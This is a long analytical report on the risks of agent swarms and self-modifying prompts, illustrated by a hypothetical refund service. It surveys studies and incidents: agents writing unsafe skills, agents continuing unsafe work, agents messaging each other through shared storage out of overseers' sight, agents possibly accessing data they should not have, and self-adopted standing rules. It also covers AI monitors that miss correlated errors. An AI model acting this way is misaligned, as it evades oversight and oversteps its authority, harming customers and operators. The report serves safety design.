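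With training, attack success rose steadily, and the average harmfulness of the answers went from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. With memory, resistance to the attacks declined more slowly than with training, but truthfulness fell faster. The model was already easy to break. The experiment had no agent learning alone and no group that received outside correction, so it can't show that either the group or its isolation caused the decline. Single agents also become less cautious as they store experience, as earlier sections described.

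The rest of the evidence comes from posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. In one example, agents joined a made-up religion called Crustafarianism. Moltbook was not a closed group, although Wang and colleagues treat it as one. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed.

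*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook had little influence on one another. Their writing drifted only modestly, they didn't adapt to feedback, and talking to one another didn't make them more alike. The paper suggests that influence lasts only if it can accumulate and shared references can stabilize. A notes file that every agent loads would allow both, so the stability of agents on Moltbook is weak evidence that groups sharing such a file would also be stable.

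### Measuring the joint effect

Few experiments test sharing between agents and self-modification together. Qi and colleagues note that earlier surveys also treated collaboration and self-improvement separately. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested agents that write their own skills, sometimes after malicious tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method produced unsafe skills, and 15 of them caused harm in a new session, but the agents didn't learn from one another. *PiSAs* (2026) compared private and shared memory, but nothing carried over from one scenario to the next.

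*Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) came closer by letting one agent learn from another's stored experience. The first agent's evaluator favoured long answers, and the second agent drew on the resulting memories. The second agent picked up the preference on an older DeepSeek model, but not on DeepSeek V4-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bias towards citing authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The tests were small, with only one run on Claude. *Always-On Agents* nevertheless cites the work to support a general claim that shared memory has no safe level of contamination.

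There is some reason to expect a joint effect when agents both work in groups and rewrite their own instructions. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguish starting an unsafe plan from adopting one. In 20 test scenarios, agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they had to continue unsafe work already in progress. The researchers created that unsafe work artificially, and they state that they did not show it spreading through a group by itself.

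Stored text can also carry one agent's habits to another. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, swapped memories between agents in a simulated society of 50. The recipient's behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly further than when they swapped the agents' persona prompts.

An experiment to isolate the joint effect would need four kinds of group with the same model, tools, tasks and number of agents. The percentages are invented examples of how often each group might break the shop's rules after a month.

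| | Notes deleted after each case | Notes kept as standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Each agent reads only its own notes** | 2% | 8% |
| **Agents read one another's notes** | 5% | 20% |

Keeping notes adds 6 points by itself and sharing them adds 3, so if the effects were independent, the last group would break the rules 11% of the time. It breaks them 20% of the time, and the extra 9 points (20 − 8 − 5 + 2) are the joint effect. Without the other three groups, an observer couldn't tell how much of the 20% came from the combination.

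The sharing condition could use the same private-store control as Abrahamsson and colleagues. But a file that three agents write also contains lessons from three times as many cases, and the extra cases alone could lead to more rule-breaking. The experiment would therefore need a fifth group, in which each agent keeps a private file but learns from as many cases as a whole sharing group. It would also be sensible to fix the design and analysis before exchanging results, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did.

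Each group would count as one observation, because agents that share a file aren't independent. Alisch and colleagues ran their society ten times from the same starting point for a similar reason. Most of their measures were stable across runs, but a single run couldn't have shown which ones. If rule-breaking varied between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 9-point joint effect with 80% probability would take about 40 groups of each kind.

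The researchers could also test whether a change persists after the agent that made it is removed. They would plant a harmless but recognizable rule through one agent, remove that agent and its notes, and let the others keep working and editing. Then they would check whether the rule was still in use and how it was worded. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers on self-evolving agents and related subjects, found little evidence on whether repairs last once agents start learning again.

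## Design rules that keep swarms and self-modifying prompts out of production

No single published guide or law appears to rule out both agent swarms and self-modifying prompts. A company that wants to keep them out of production has to combine engineering advice from Anthropic and Cognition (which makes the coding agent Devin), ordinary software release practice, and remedies from the experiments described above. Anthropic and Cognition agree on much, but both sell agents that direct other agents, and neither advises against every multi-agent system.

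### Rules on agents

The most general rule is to start with one agent, or with a fixed workflow if engineers know the steps in advance. Anthropic recommended in 2024 that developers add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. In January 2026, Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* repeated the advice and reported that some teams had spent months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. If one agent handles a refund case for 5 cents, 1,000 cases a day cost the shop 50 euros, and a multi-agent system would cost 150 to 500 euros.

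Anthropic names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one: when material from one subtask clutters the context for another, when parts of the work can run in parallel, and when specialized agents would choose tools better or stay more focused. A single agent often struggles with 20 or more tools, but a refund agent needs about six.

A single agent can't lose details in handoffs, and nobody has to work out which agent caused a failure. Before approving a team, the shop can run it and the single agent on the same past cases with the same token budget. The rule hurts performance on work that divides well, such as the financial analysis on which Kim and colleagues' teams did much better than a single agent.

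If the shop uses several agents, it needs caps on their number, on how many levels of helpers they can create, on running time and on spending. Anthropic recommends a maximum number of iterations, and the sample code in its January guide stops after three failed attempts. The other caps matter because agents multiply quickly. If every agent may create three helpers, one level of helpers makes four agents and three levels make 40 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27).

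Each cap catches something the others miss. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that kept answering each other used so few tokens a day that a daily spending limit would probably not have stopped them, but a time limit would have. The harness should do the counting, because a model can lose track of its steps when its history is summarized. An engineer can test the caps by giving the system an impossible task and checking that it stops and passes the case to an employee. Some long but legitimate cases will also hit the caps, and an employee will have to finish them.

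Cognition's main rule is that one agent makes changes while the others only read. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, its co-founder Walden Yan (2025) advised most people against multi-agent systems because agents working in parallel make small unstated decisions that conflict, for example about style or unusual cases. Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that a narrower class of systems now works, in which several agents contribute analysis but only one writes. Yan still calls unstructured swarms, in which arbitrary networks of agents negotiate with each other, "mostly a distraction".

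In one of Cognition's arrangements, a second agent reviews the code Devin writes. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review works best when the reviewer starts without the writer's context, partly because models reason less well over long inputs. Yan also argues that two copies of a model are less biased towards each other's work than a person reviewing their own. The correlated errors measured in other studies are a reason for doubt, and Cognition's figures leave out bugs that both agents missed.

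In another arrangement, a cheap model does the work and can call a stronger one. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for this because it could not identify when to call the stronger model. One of Yan's remedies is a fixed trigger, such as always calling the stronger model when code changes conflict.

An engineer can check that only one agent writes by listing which agent holds credentials for each tool that changes anything, then attempting a change from every other agent and confirming that the tool rejects it. Allowing only one writer slows large jobs, so Cognition has loosened the rule for them by having a manager agent split a task among child agents and combine their results. Yan reports that this took a lot of work, because managers wrongly acted as if child agents had the same information they did, and child agents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to other child agents.

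Helpers should return their results to an orchestrator in a fixed format that ordinary code checks. Anthropic recommends such checks between the steps of a workflow. In a customer support example from its January guide, a helper reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, which keeps the main agent's context short.

In the case of the 180-euro mixer, the courier helper would fill in the courier's record number and the inquiry's status, which could only be "open", "accepted" or "rejected". Code would then open that record and compare its status with the reported one. The comparison matters more than the format, because a well-formed report can still be false. An engineer can test both by sending malformed reports and false ones.

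A model can check work that code can't, but Anthropic warns that such verifiers often run one or two tests and declare success. It recommends telling them exactly which tests to run, including tests with inputs that should fail.

Fixed formats lose detail. A customer's remark that the box arrived open may matter, but the form has no field for it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares handoffs between agents to a game of telephone. The orchestrator therefore needs access to the original messages as well as the forms.

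Finally, agents on separate tasks should not share a store that they can all write to. Anthropic's related but weaker advice is to keep work that needs shared state within one agent. The stricter rule follows from the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues and from the OpenAI incident, in which agents used shared storage to send messages. For the forty refund instances, the stricter rule reduces the number of possible links from 1,560 to zero.

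An engineer can check that instances are isolated by having one write a random word everywhere it can, including caches and comment fields, and then searching for that word from another instance. Isolation also prevents agents from learning from one another. For example, each instance would have to discover for itself that the northern depot scans its parcels late, until an employee adds the fact to the next release.

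### Rules on prompts

The rules on prompts mostly apply normal software release practice to instruction text.

| Rule | Hazard it removes | How to check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions are read-only in service | The agent turns one case into a standing rule | Try to edit every instruction file with the agent's own credentials | The agent repeats known mistakes until the next release |
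| Every trace records the version and hash of the instructions | Nobody can tell which text the agent was using | Search the traces for hashes that aren't on the approved list | A little storage and engineering time |
| Only a tested and approved release changes the prompt | Drift through edits that each look acceptable | Match every hash in use to test results and a named approver | Slower improvement, and test cases to maintain |
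| An agent's edits are only proposals | The system approves its own changes | Confirm that no agent loads the proposals | Employees' time |
| Memory is separate from instructions and included in rollback | Notes outlast the prompt under which the agent wrote them | Practise a rollback and rerun the tests | True and useful notes disappear too |
| Hard limits are in software | The agent breaks a rule that a summary dropped or reworded | Request a forbidden action directly | Programming work, and more cases for employees |

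A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the hash. It is more reliable than a version number, because someone can edit a file without changing the number. The hash has to cover everything the harness loads as instructions, including skill files. It can't cover a model that runs on another company's computers, so the trace should also record the exact name of the model version.

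Testing a release takes time. Yan told Anthropic that Cognition keeps a long set of tests so it can switch Devin to a new model without losing behaviour users rely on. For a new prompt, the shop would compare its results with those of every version approved so far, as Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest. It could then send 5% of its customers to the new prompt, as Arsanjani and Bustos recommend.

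At 1,000 cases a day, that is 50 cases. If the old prompt mishandles 2% of cases and the new one 4%, the shop needs about 770 cases on the new prompt, or about 15 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A prompt that changes every day could never complete such a trial. If a release turns out to be harmful, the shop can still return to an approved version quickly, because that needs no new trial.

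If forty instances each propose three notes a day, an employee has 120 to review, which takes four hours at two minutes each. The employee will probably start approving them without much thought, so it is better to limit the number of proposals and have software group similar ones.

The shop can keep a useful memory if it stores facts in fixed fields, such as a customer's preferred contact method, the case that fact came from and an expiry date. The memory then has no field for a rule like "customers who mention a lawyer get their refund at once". Rollback should restore the memory and the prompt together, because leftover notes can keep affecting the agent, as in Tallam's first test.

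Software limits need as much care as prompts. If the payment tool only refuses single payments above 200 euros, an agent can still refund a 900-euro oven in five payments of 180, so the tool must add up all payments on an order. It must also take approvals from an employee's own login, not from a field that the agent fills in. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from European law that any cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems that use tools must deal with permissions in the system's architecture, outside the model. Some rules can't be written as code, so the model or an employee must still judge, for example, whether a crack in a photograph is new.

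### The refund service under the rules

Suppose the shop has the system from the earlier examples, in which forty refund instances share a folder and rewrite their own prompt, and the refund, support and claims agents share a notes file. The shop could convert it in seven steps, starting with those that limit losses.

1. **Put the limits in the payment tool.** The tool refuses any payment that takes an order above 200 euros without an employee's approval, any refund more than 30 days after delivery, and any refund without a photograph on file. It also has a daily ceiling. If 700 customers a day have valid claims averaging 45 euros, normal refunds come to 31,500 euros, so a ceiling of 40,000 leaves room for a busy day.
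2. **Freeze the instructions.** The shop archives every prompt, note and shared file for later investigation. It restores the last approved prompt with an empty memory and makes the files read-only. Employees then treat the archived notes as proposals and check each one before using it.
3. **Turn routine cases into a workflow.** Code looks up the order, asks for a photograph, calls the model once to judge whether it shows damage, and sends valid claims to the payment tool.
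4. **Give each difficult case to one agent.** Two read-only helpers search the courier's records and past correspondence. They can't message each other or create more helpers, and they report on fixed forms that code compares with the source records.
5. **Set the caps.** A case gets at most two helpers, 20 model calls, ten minutes and 50 cents. When it reaches any of these, an employee takes over. Code also sends some kinds of cases straight to an employee, such as threats of legal action, so that the service doesn't depend on the model knowing when to ask.
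6. **Separate the storage.** The harness gives each instance a temporary folder and deletes it after the case. Agents record outcomes in customer records by choosing from a fixed list, because a free comment field would let them leave messages for one another. The support and claims agents get their own approved prompts, and the shared notes file goes.
7. **Label the release and practise undoing it.** Every trace carries the release's hash. Before launch, the shop runs 200 old cases, halts every instance at once, restores the earlier release and confirms that its results are the same as before, within normal variation.

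The redesigned service would catch the failures from the earlier examples. An agent might still believe a message claiming that a manager had approved the oven refund, but the payment tool would find no approval and block the refund. The tool wouldn't stop the 180-euro mixer payment, which is below the limit, but the comparison in step 4 would, because the helper's form lists the inquiry as "accepted" while the courier's record still shows it as open. The service would refer the customer with the broken whisk and no working phone to an employee, and any exception the agent suggested would wait for review.

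The model can still misjudge a photograph, and a customer can still send a picture of old damage. The shop can estimate from tests how often these mistakes happen, because the same release handles every case until the next release. The drawbacks are that customers with unusual cases wait longer and the agent may repeat a mistake for two weeks after an employee notices it.

### What the law and official guidance require

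None of the laws and official guidance below bans agent swarms or self-modifying prompts. They require records, human control and, after some changes, a new assessment, and much of this applies only to certain systems.

The EU AI Act reserves most of its substantive duties for "high-risk" systems, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). These include systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer service agent that issues refunds as high-risk only if it is also part of credit or insurance decisions. The shop's agent would probably be high-risk if it decided who could pay for an oven in instalments. Otherwise, the shop's main duties are to tell customers they are dealing with AI and to follow data protection law.

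The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most high-risk systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It seems to be an open question whether a system's edits to its own prompt could count as such a change.

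Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the text, which requires the logs to help identify situations that could lead to certain risks or to a "substantial modification" of the system. A hash of the instructions in every trace would help by showing when they changed. The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight, including the ability to override the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. In a swarm, that button would have to halt every instance, including those created by other agents.

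A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. This definition is in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a modified system is legally a new one. The modified system needs a new assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most of the sensitive uses.

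According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications under the Act if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and documented them. For example, a lender might specify that its agent can choose among twenty tested ways of asking for documents. It would be much harder to exempt an agent that rewrites its own lending rules, because nobody can assess rules that don't exist yet. CERRE notes that even planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

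CERRE also proposes that official guidance cover changes to agent scaffolding and revised system prompts that enable new capabilities, since both may alter a system's risk. In one of its examples, a personnel department changes the scoring weights in a recruitment system through the vendor's own settings. This may change the system's risk even though the code and training data stay the same, and rewriting a prompt can do the same.

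Nannini and colleagues point out that European product law developed its idea of modification for separate events, such as a software update, but an agent that changes gradually through its memory may have no single event to assess. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This is the closest any of these sources comes to excluding self-modifying prompts, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the law and covers only those agents.

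The main guidance so far on groups of agents is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats connected agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by dividing the work among agents that each seem harmless. The amended Act also lists "Agentic AI" among the kinds of system that independent assessment bodies can apply to assess, which suggests that the Act doesn't ban agents.

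Assessing each part separately can still miss problems in how the parts interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may then work less well because they were tested with the old estimates. It's possible that neither system would count as substantially modified, and CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility. In a swarm, the connections between agents can change from run to run, which would make such effects harder to anticipate.

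The technical standards that would turn these duties into detailed requirements are not finished. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) counted three available in draft for public comment, with most still in preparation. Nannini and colleagues report that the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from the software security organization OWASP, came too late to influence the draft cybersecurity standard. The list classifies threats to agents, so it can help a company decide what to test, but it isn't law or a list of banned designs.

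Data protection law already applies to the shop. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on AI agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarize. The guidance says that the organization that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains responsible for how it handles personal data. An agent's memory must be separated by user and purpose, kept for strictly limited periods, and designed so that people's data can be erased. A notes file that mixes lessons from many customers would have trouble meeting these conditions. The same month, the Dutch authority warned that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems pose serious risks, for which the organization using them is fully accountable.

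The Spanish guidance also has a rule of thumb that an agent should not combine three things without human oversight: untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and autonomous action that affects people. The refund agent reads customers' messages, opens their records and triggers payments, so it arguably combines all three. In the redesigned service, employees approve refunds above 200 euros, but smaller ones go out automatically under the payment tool's rules. Whether that is enough oversight is a legal judgement. A cautious shop could have an employee release the small refunds in one batch each evening, though customers would then wait a few hours for their money.

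## Whether excluding them is justified

The design rules cost money and sometimes performance, so a company needs to know whether the argument behind them holds. It has four premises:

1. A company should deploy a system only if it can audit and control it.
2. Audit and control require a fixed release that the company has tested.
3. A swarm or a self-modifying prompt leaves the company without such a release.
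4. No safeguard available today makes up for that.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should keep both designs out of production. But the premises aren't equally strong, and some apply better to self-modifying prompts than to swarms.

### How well the premises hold

The case for requiring audit and control is weakest where a failure would do little damage. *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms*, an essay on jedi.be, considers 44,000 lines of agent-written code that no person has read. It recommends setting an agent's autonomy by the damage it could do, because the likelihood of failure is basically unknowable. By that measure, a tool that suggests names for a new kettle needs no audit.

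A more serious objection is that companies already rely on employees, whose reasoning they can't replay and whose habits change with experience. But an employee handles a few dozen cases a day and makes mistakes that not all colleagues share. Forty instances that load the same bad line make the same mistake in every case that line covers. It is reasonable to demand more of software that acts on that scale.

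Audit and control are possible without a fixed release. If the harness archives every version of the prompt, the operator can reconstruct or restore any of them. Prediction is harder, because a test result stops applying when the prompt changes. To be predictable from tests, a version has to stay in service for longer than it takes to test. Prediction matters less if something checks every output before it takes effect, because the check can stop a bad output no matter how often the system produces one.

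A self-modifying prompt leaves the company without a fixed release almost by definition. The case for excluding swarms is less clear. If a group of agents has fixed models, prompts and tools and starts every run with empty storage, the company can test the whole group as a unit, just as it tests a single agent whose answers vary. If 300 runs pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). The company would still struggle to find the cause of any failure it saw, and very large swarms cost too much to run hundreds of times. Once members keep notes between runs or can reach outside agents, each run starts from a different state and the test results no longer apply.

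The argument depends most on the premise that no available safeguard makes up for the loss. If one did, a company could accept the rest of the argument and still deploy both designs. New technology is also more likely to overturn this premise than any of the others, and most of the disagreement about swarms and self-editing is about whether it already has.

### What large teams add

The gains from large teams of agents can be very large. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* describes an 88-hour run with around 10,000 agents working at once. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, by Models Do Things, describes two coding projects from early 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran 2,000 agents for a week to write a web browser, and Anthropic had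 16 instances of Claude work in parallel to write a C compiler that could build a working Linux system.

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent that had the same total computing power, so they show what large teams can do but not how much the team adds. The evidence on that question, much of it collected in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, suggests that the main benefit of teams is speed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said of the Navier–Stokes result that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". OpenAI doesn't know whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as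 well, because testing that was too expensive.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much the returns diminish as agents are added. If n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, a λ (lambda) of 1 means that the work divides perfectly. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a hundred agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast as one and use 4 to 10 times as much computation for the same result. If the same range held for the Navier–Stokes run, which is a big assumption, 10,000 agents were 100 to 630 times as fast as one, and a single agent would have needed one to six years.

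Some evidence favors using teams of agents. In a September 2026 paper that Understanding AI also describes, researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. In one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

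For most deployed services, the loss from excluding swarms is probably small. Forty separate instances can already handle forty customers at once, and they don't need to communicate to refund a kettle. A company that bans swarms can still use an orchestrator with helpers, which did about as well as a swarm in Kim and colleagues' tests. The loss is largest in research and software development, where finishing in four days rather than a year can justify a very large bill.

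### What self-editing adds

Systems that rewrite their own instructions have reportedly made large gains on tasks with a clear pass or fail. jedi.be's *Self-Tuning Context* describes an optimizer called GEPA, in which a model reads the error logs from real tasks, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a better instruction file. On a set of coding tasks, Claude Haiku's pass rate rose from 79% to 98%. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a ten-line agent grew into a 300-line system and its score rose from 32% to 89%.

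A company can get these gains offline, without a self-modifying prompt, because the output is a text file that an engineer can review and freeze. This review may get harder over time, though. The essay warns that after fifty rounds the file can become a pile of unexplained rules.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, went further and let an agent edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The agent did household tasks in a text simulation. Between work sessions, it read its own records and found that about a third of its steps had produced no action because its replies hit the length limit first. It traced the problem to a pattern in its internal activations and rewrote one block of weights. After 13 comparisons with the unedited version, it had to pass a final test on 256 tasks that the researchers had withheld from it.

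The edited agent succeeded on 45.2% of new tasks and the original on 41.6%. The agent had four such sessions and kept one edit. In another session, it completed more tasks in its own small tests after an edit, but it withdrew the edit because the reserved tasks didn't confirm the improvement. A smaller model changed its weights without testing them, and its edit failed the final test. The gain is modest, and bad edits were rejected largely because of the reserved tasks. Employees also can't read a change to a model's weights as they can a new line in a prompt.

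The gains shrink when tasks vary more. Hu's (2026) master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, studied agents that meet each task only once and carry lessons forward, conditions close to those of a live service. The agents used the itemized notes of Agentic Context Engineering. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use than AppWorld, they did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing.

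Hu then audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and the evidence also showed an agent error in only 35. An agent learning from the other 39 would have drawn lessons from mistakes it may not have made. Because Hu chose tasks with many failures, the audit doesn't measure how flawed Toolathlon is overall.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a similar result for skill files. Files written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on one benchmark, while files written by models brought no measurable gain. Several newer methods aim to close that gap. For now, self-editing works best where tasks recur and software can check the answers, and in those conditions a company can also optimize the prompt offline. A company that freezes its prompt mainly gives up improvement between releases.

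### Ban them, bound them or monitor them

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that governments should outlaw large swarms, which goes further than a company rule. He reasons that agents need human supervision, and that no person or team could keep track of more than a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten".

The number is a guess, but there is some support for a limit. Closely reviewing one run of ten agents can already take a person about three hours. Larger groups can also reason worse. Thomson Reuters describes an experiment in which agents pool what they see to identify a flag. Sixteen agents could recognize the French flag, but 64 split into camps, with one insisting on France and another on Peru.

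The number of agents is still a poor measure of danger. The shop's forty refund instances exceed Davenport's limit, but if they share no storage, none can mislead another. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* were well under the limit, yet they kept each other busy for nine days. A ban would also be a poor fit for Davenport's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had intended most of those agents to work alone. A law would have to cover the storage that connected them, whether or not anyone meant to build a swarm. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, likewise argue that safety will depend on the environment that agents share.

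Newport would strongly constrain all systems that run a model in a loop and hold their operators strictly liable for the damage. Liability has the advantage of covering swarms nobody planned. It would change little for the refund service, since the shop already pays for its own bad refunds, but it matters when outsiders bear the harm.

The bounded position accepts self-editing under conditions. Chen, Wang and Qu distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and people who audit the results and decide what to deploy. In one example, a trading agent can change only a human-readable scoring guide. Because markets are noisy, the agent can't easily tell a flaw in its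 logic from bad luck. People can compare versions of the guide and restore an old one.

Limits on the form of an edit give only partial protection. In *Sports Agent* (2026), a data-analysis system, a change to the system prompt must state a principle that holds across tasks and can't contain particular values or answers. This rule would keep "refund 900 euros for a broken oven" out of the refund agent's prompt, but "Do not ask upset customers for photographs" would probably be allowed because it reads like a principle.

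The most detailed proposal for testing edits comes from Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. The agent may propose anything, but it doesn't control the test. An edit takes effect in stages:

1. The company freezes the edited version and only then draws fresh test cases.
2. The edit must improve a main objective by a margin set in advance, compared with the current version.
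3. It must not reduce any protected ability by more than a set amount, compared with a fixed reference version.
4. It must pass mandatory checks, such as tool permissions, that a high score can't offset.
5. It goes to a small share of traffic before it goes to everyone.

If an AI judge does the scoring, the company uses a separate sample to compare the judge with a trusted procedure. It repeats this comparison for every edit, because an edit may change the agent's style in ways that happen to raise the judge's scores.

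The difficulty is the number of cases. Lonkar uses a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes very little about the scores. Suppose the shop wants to rule out a loss of more than ε on one protected ability, accepts a probability α of being wrong, and the two versions score the same in the sample. It then needs about

n = 2 × ln(1/α) / ε²

cases. With ε at 2 percentage points and α at 5%, that is about 15,000 fresh cases, or 15 days of the shop's traffic, before any cases for checking the judge. A series of edits makes it harder, because the chances of error add up. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) handles this by giving each new edit a shrinking share of one overall error budget. If the shop starts at 2.5% and halves the share each time, the first edit needs about 18,000 cases and the tenth about 50,000. Sharper statistical methods would need fewer,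 but not so few that the prompt could change every night.

Gated self-editing is therefore close to ordinary release practice, except that a model writes the changes. That is a good reason to allow it, but it doesn't weaken the argument against ungated editing. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent.

Others expect AI to do the supervising. *On agent swarms*, from av.codes, reports that every agent run stalls at the steps that need a judgement call, and that one person can make only a handful of those an hour. If a hundred agents each need one decision an hour and a person can make five, the company needs 20 people. The proposed solution is to have agents control other agents.

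A checker can be useful without being perfect, so the usual objection that someone has to check the checkers, which the jedi.be essay on coding swarms also makes, is weak. The stronger objection is that monitors built on similar models tend to miss the same errors, and they still name the wrong step in most long runs. Davenport reports that researchers at Google DeepMind, who also count on agents to monitor one another, call how to do this an important unsolved problem. The evidence so far doesn't support letting monitors replace either the people or the fixed release.

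### Four hard cases

Whether excluding agent swarms and self-modifying prompts is justified depends largely on whether people can check the output before it takes effect and whether they can undo mistakes.

| System | Undoing a mistake | Checking the output first | Swarm | Self-modifying prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only research team | Easy: discard the report | Mostly possible | Acceptable with limits on what it reads | Little to gain |
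| Coding team with full tests | Easy until the software ships | Possible for whatever the tests cover | Acceptable in an isolated environment | Acceptable if people review the files |
| Personal assistant with memory | Easy for drafts, hard for sent messages | Possible if the user sees drafts | Exclude | New rules need the user's consent |
| Payment system | Hard | Only partly possible | Exclude | Exclude |

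*Agent swarms*, from Britain's environment department, Defra, describes a trial in which specialist agents work on policy analysis under an orchestrator and a person approves the result. Even without the orchestrator, a research team like this could do little harm if its agents could only read and the harness deleted their storage after each run. A reader can check the team's claims by opening the sources, except for a claim that no relevant study exists. The agents' read access also needs limits. Davenport reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI said it "couldn't rule out" that its agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to a solution, and checking the proof would not reveal whether they had.

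When a team of agents writes code, the company deploys the code and not the swarm, so the product can be a fixed release even if the process that made it was chaotic. The strength of this argument depends on the tests. A computer-checked proof is correct if the checker accepts it and the statement is the intended one, but ordinary software can pass every test and still contain a security hole. The jedi.be essay cites estimates that 12% to 65% of generated code snippets break basic security standards, and it recommends tools that don't rely on a language model, such as static analysers and databases of known vulnerabilities. The argument also requires that the agents can't edit the tests or deploy their own code. A team that can do either is a production system and belongs with the harder cases.

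Banning memory would make personal assistants much less useful, since they would forget everything. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* gives two examples from the new personal agents, which include OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. One agent noticed that its user had put the wrong project number in an email about a permit, and drafted a correction. Muse noticed that an airline credit was about to expire and, when asked, contacted the airline to request an extension.

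In both examples, the agent noticed the problem itself, but the user still had a say in what happened next. That is a sensible limit. The assistant can store facts freely, but it should get the user's consent before adopting a new standing rule such as "send corrections without asking". Liang and colleagues' agents turned a remark about one chore into this sort of rule. The user's consent makes the rule an approved change and no longer a self-modification. Consent is a weak safeguard if the assistant asks for it too often, so it should ask only about rules and irreversible actions.

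The case for exclusion is clearest for the payment system. Customers have a reason to mislead the agent, the same mistake can recur hundreds of times, and a rollback doesn't recover the money. Suppose the refund agent's own edits save the shop 100 euros a day by avoiding 20 referrals to employees at 5 euros each. If one bad line then causes 50 wrong refunds a day of 45 euros each, and the shop finds it after ten days, the loss is 22,500 euros, or 225 days of savings. Reviewed releases would capture most of the same savings with a delay of a few weeks.

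The shop could change even this case by making payments easier to undo. If it held every refund overnight, ordinary code could compare the day's total and the number of refunds without photographs with the usual figures, and an employee could cancel the batch if they looked wrong. The bad line would then only delay refunds by a night. But the hold only catches mistakes that show up in the figures. If the agent had instead learned to accept photographs of old damage, the batch would look normal, and the money would go out in the morning.
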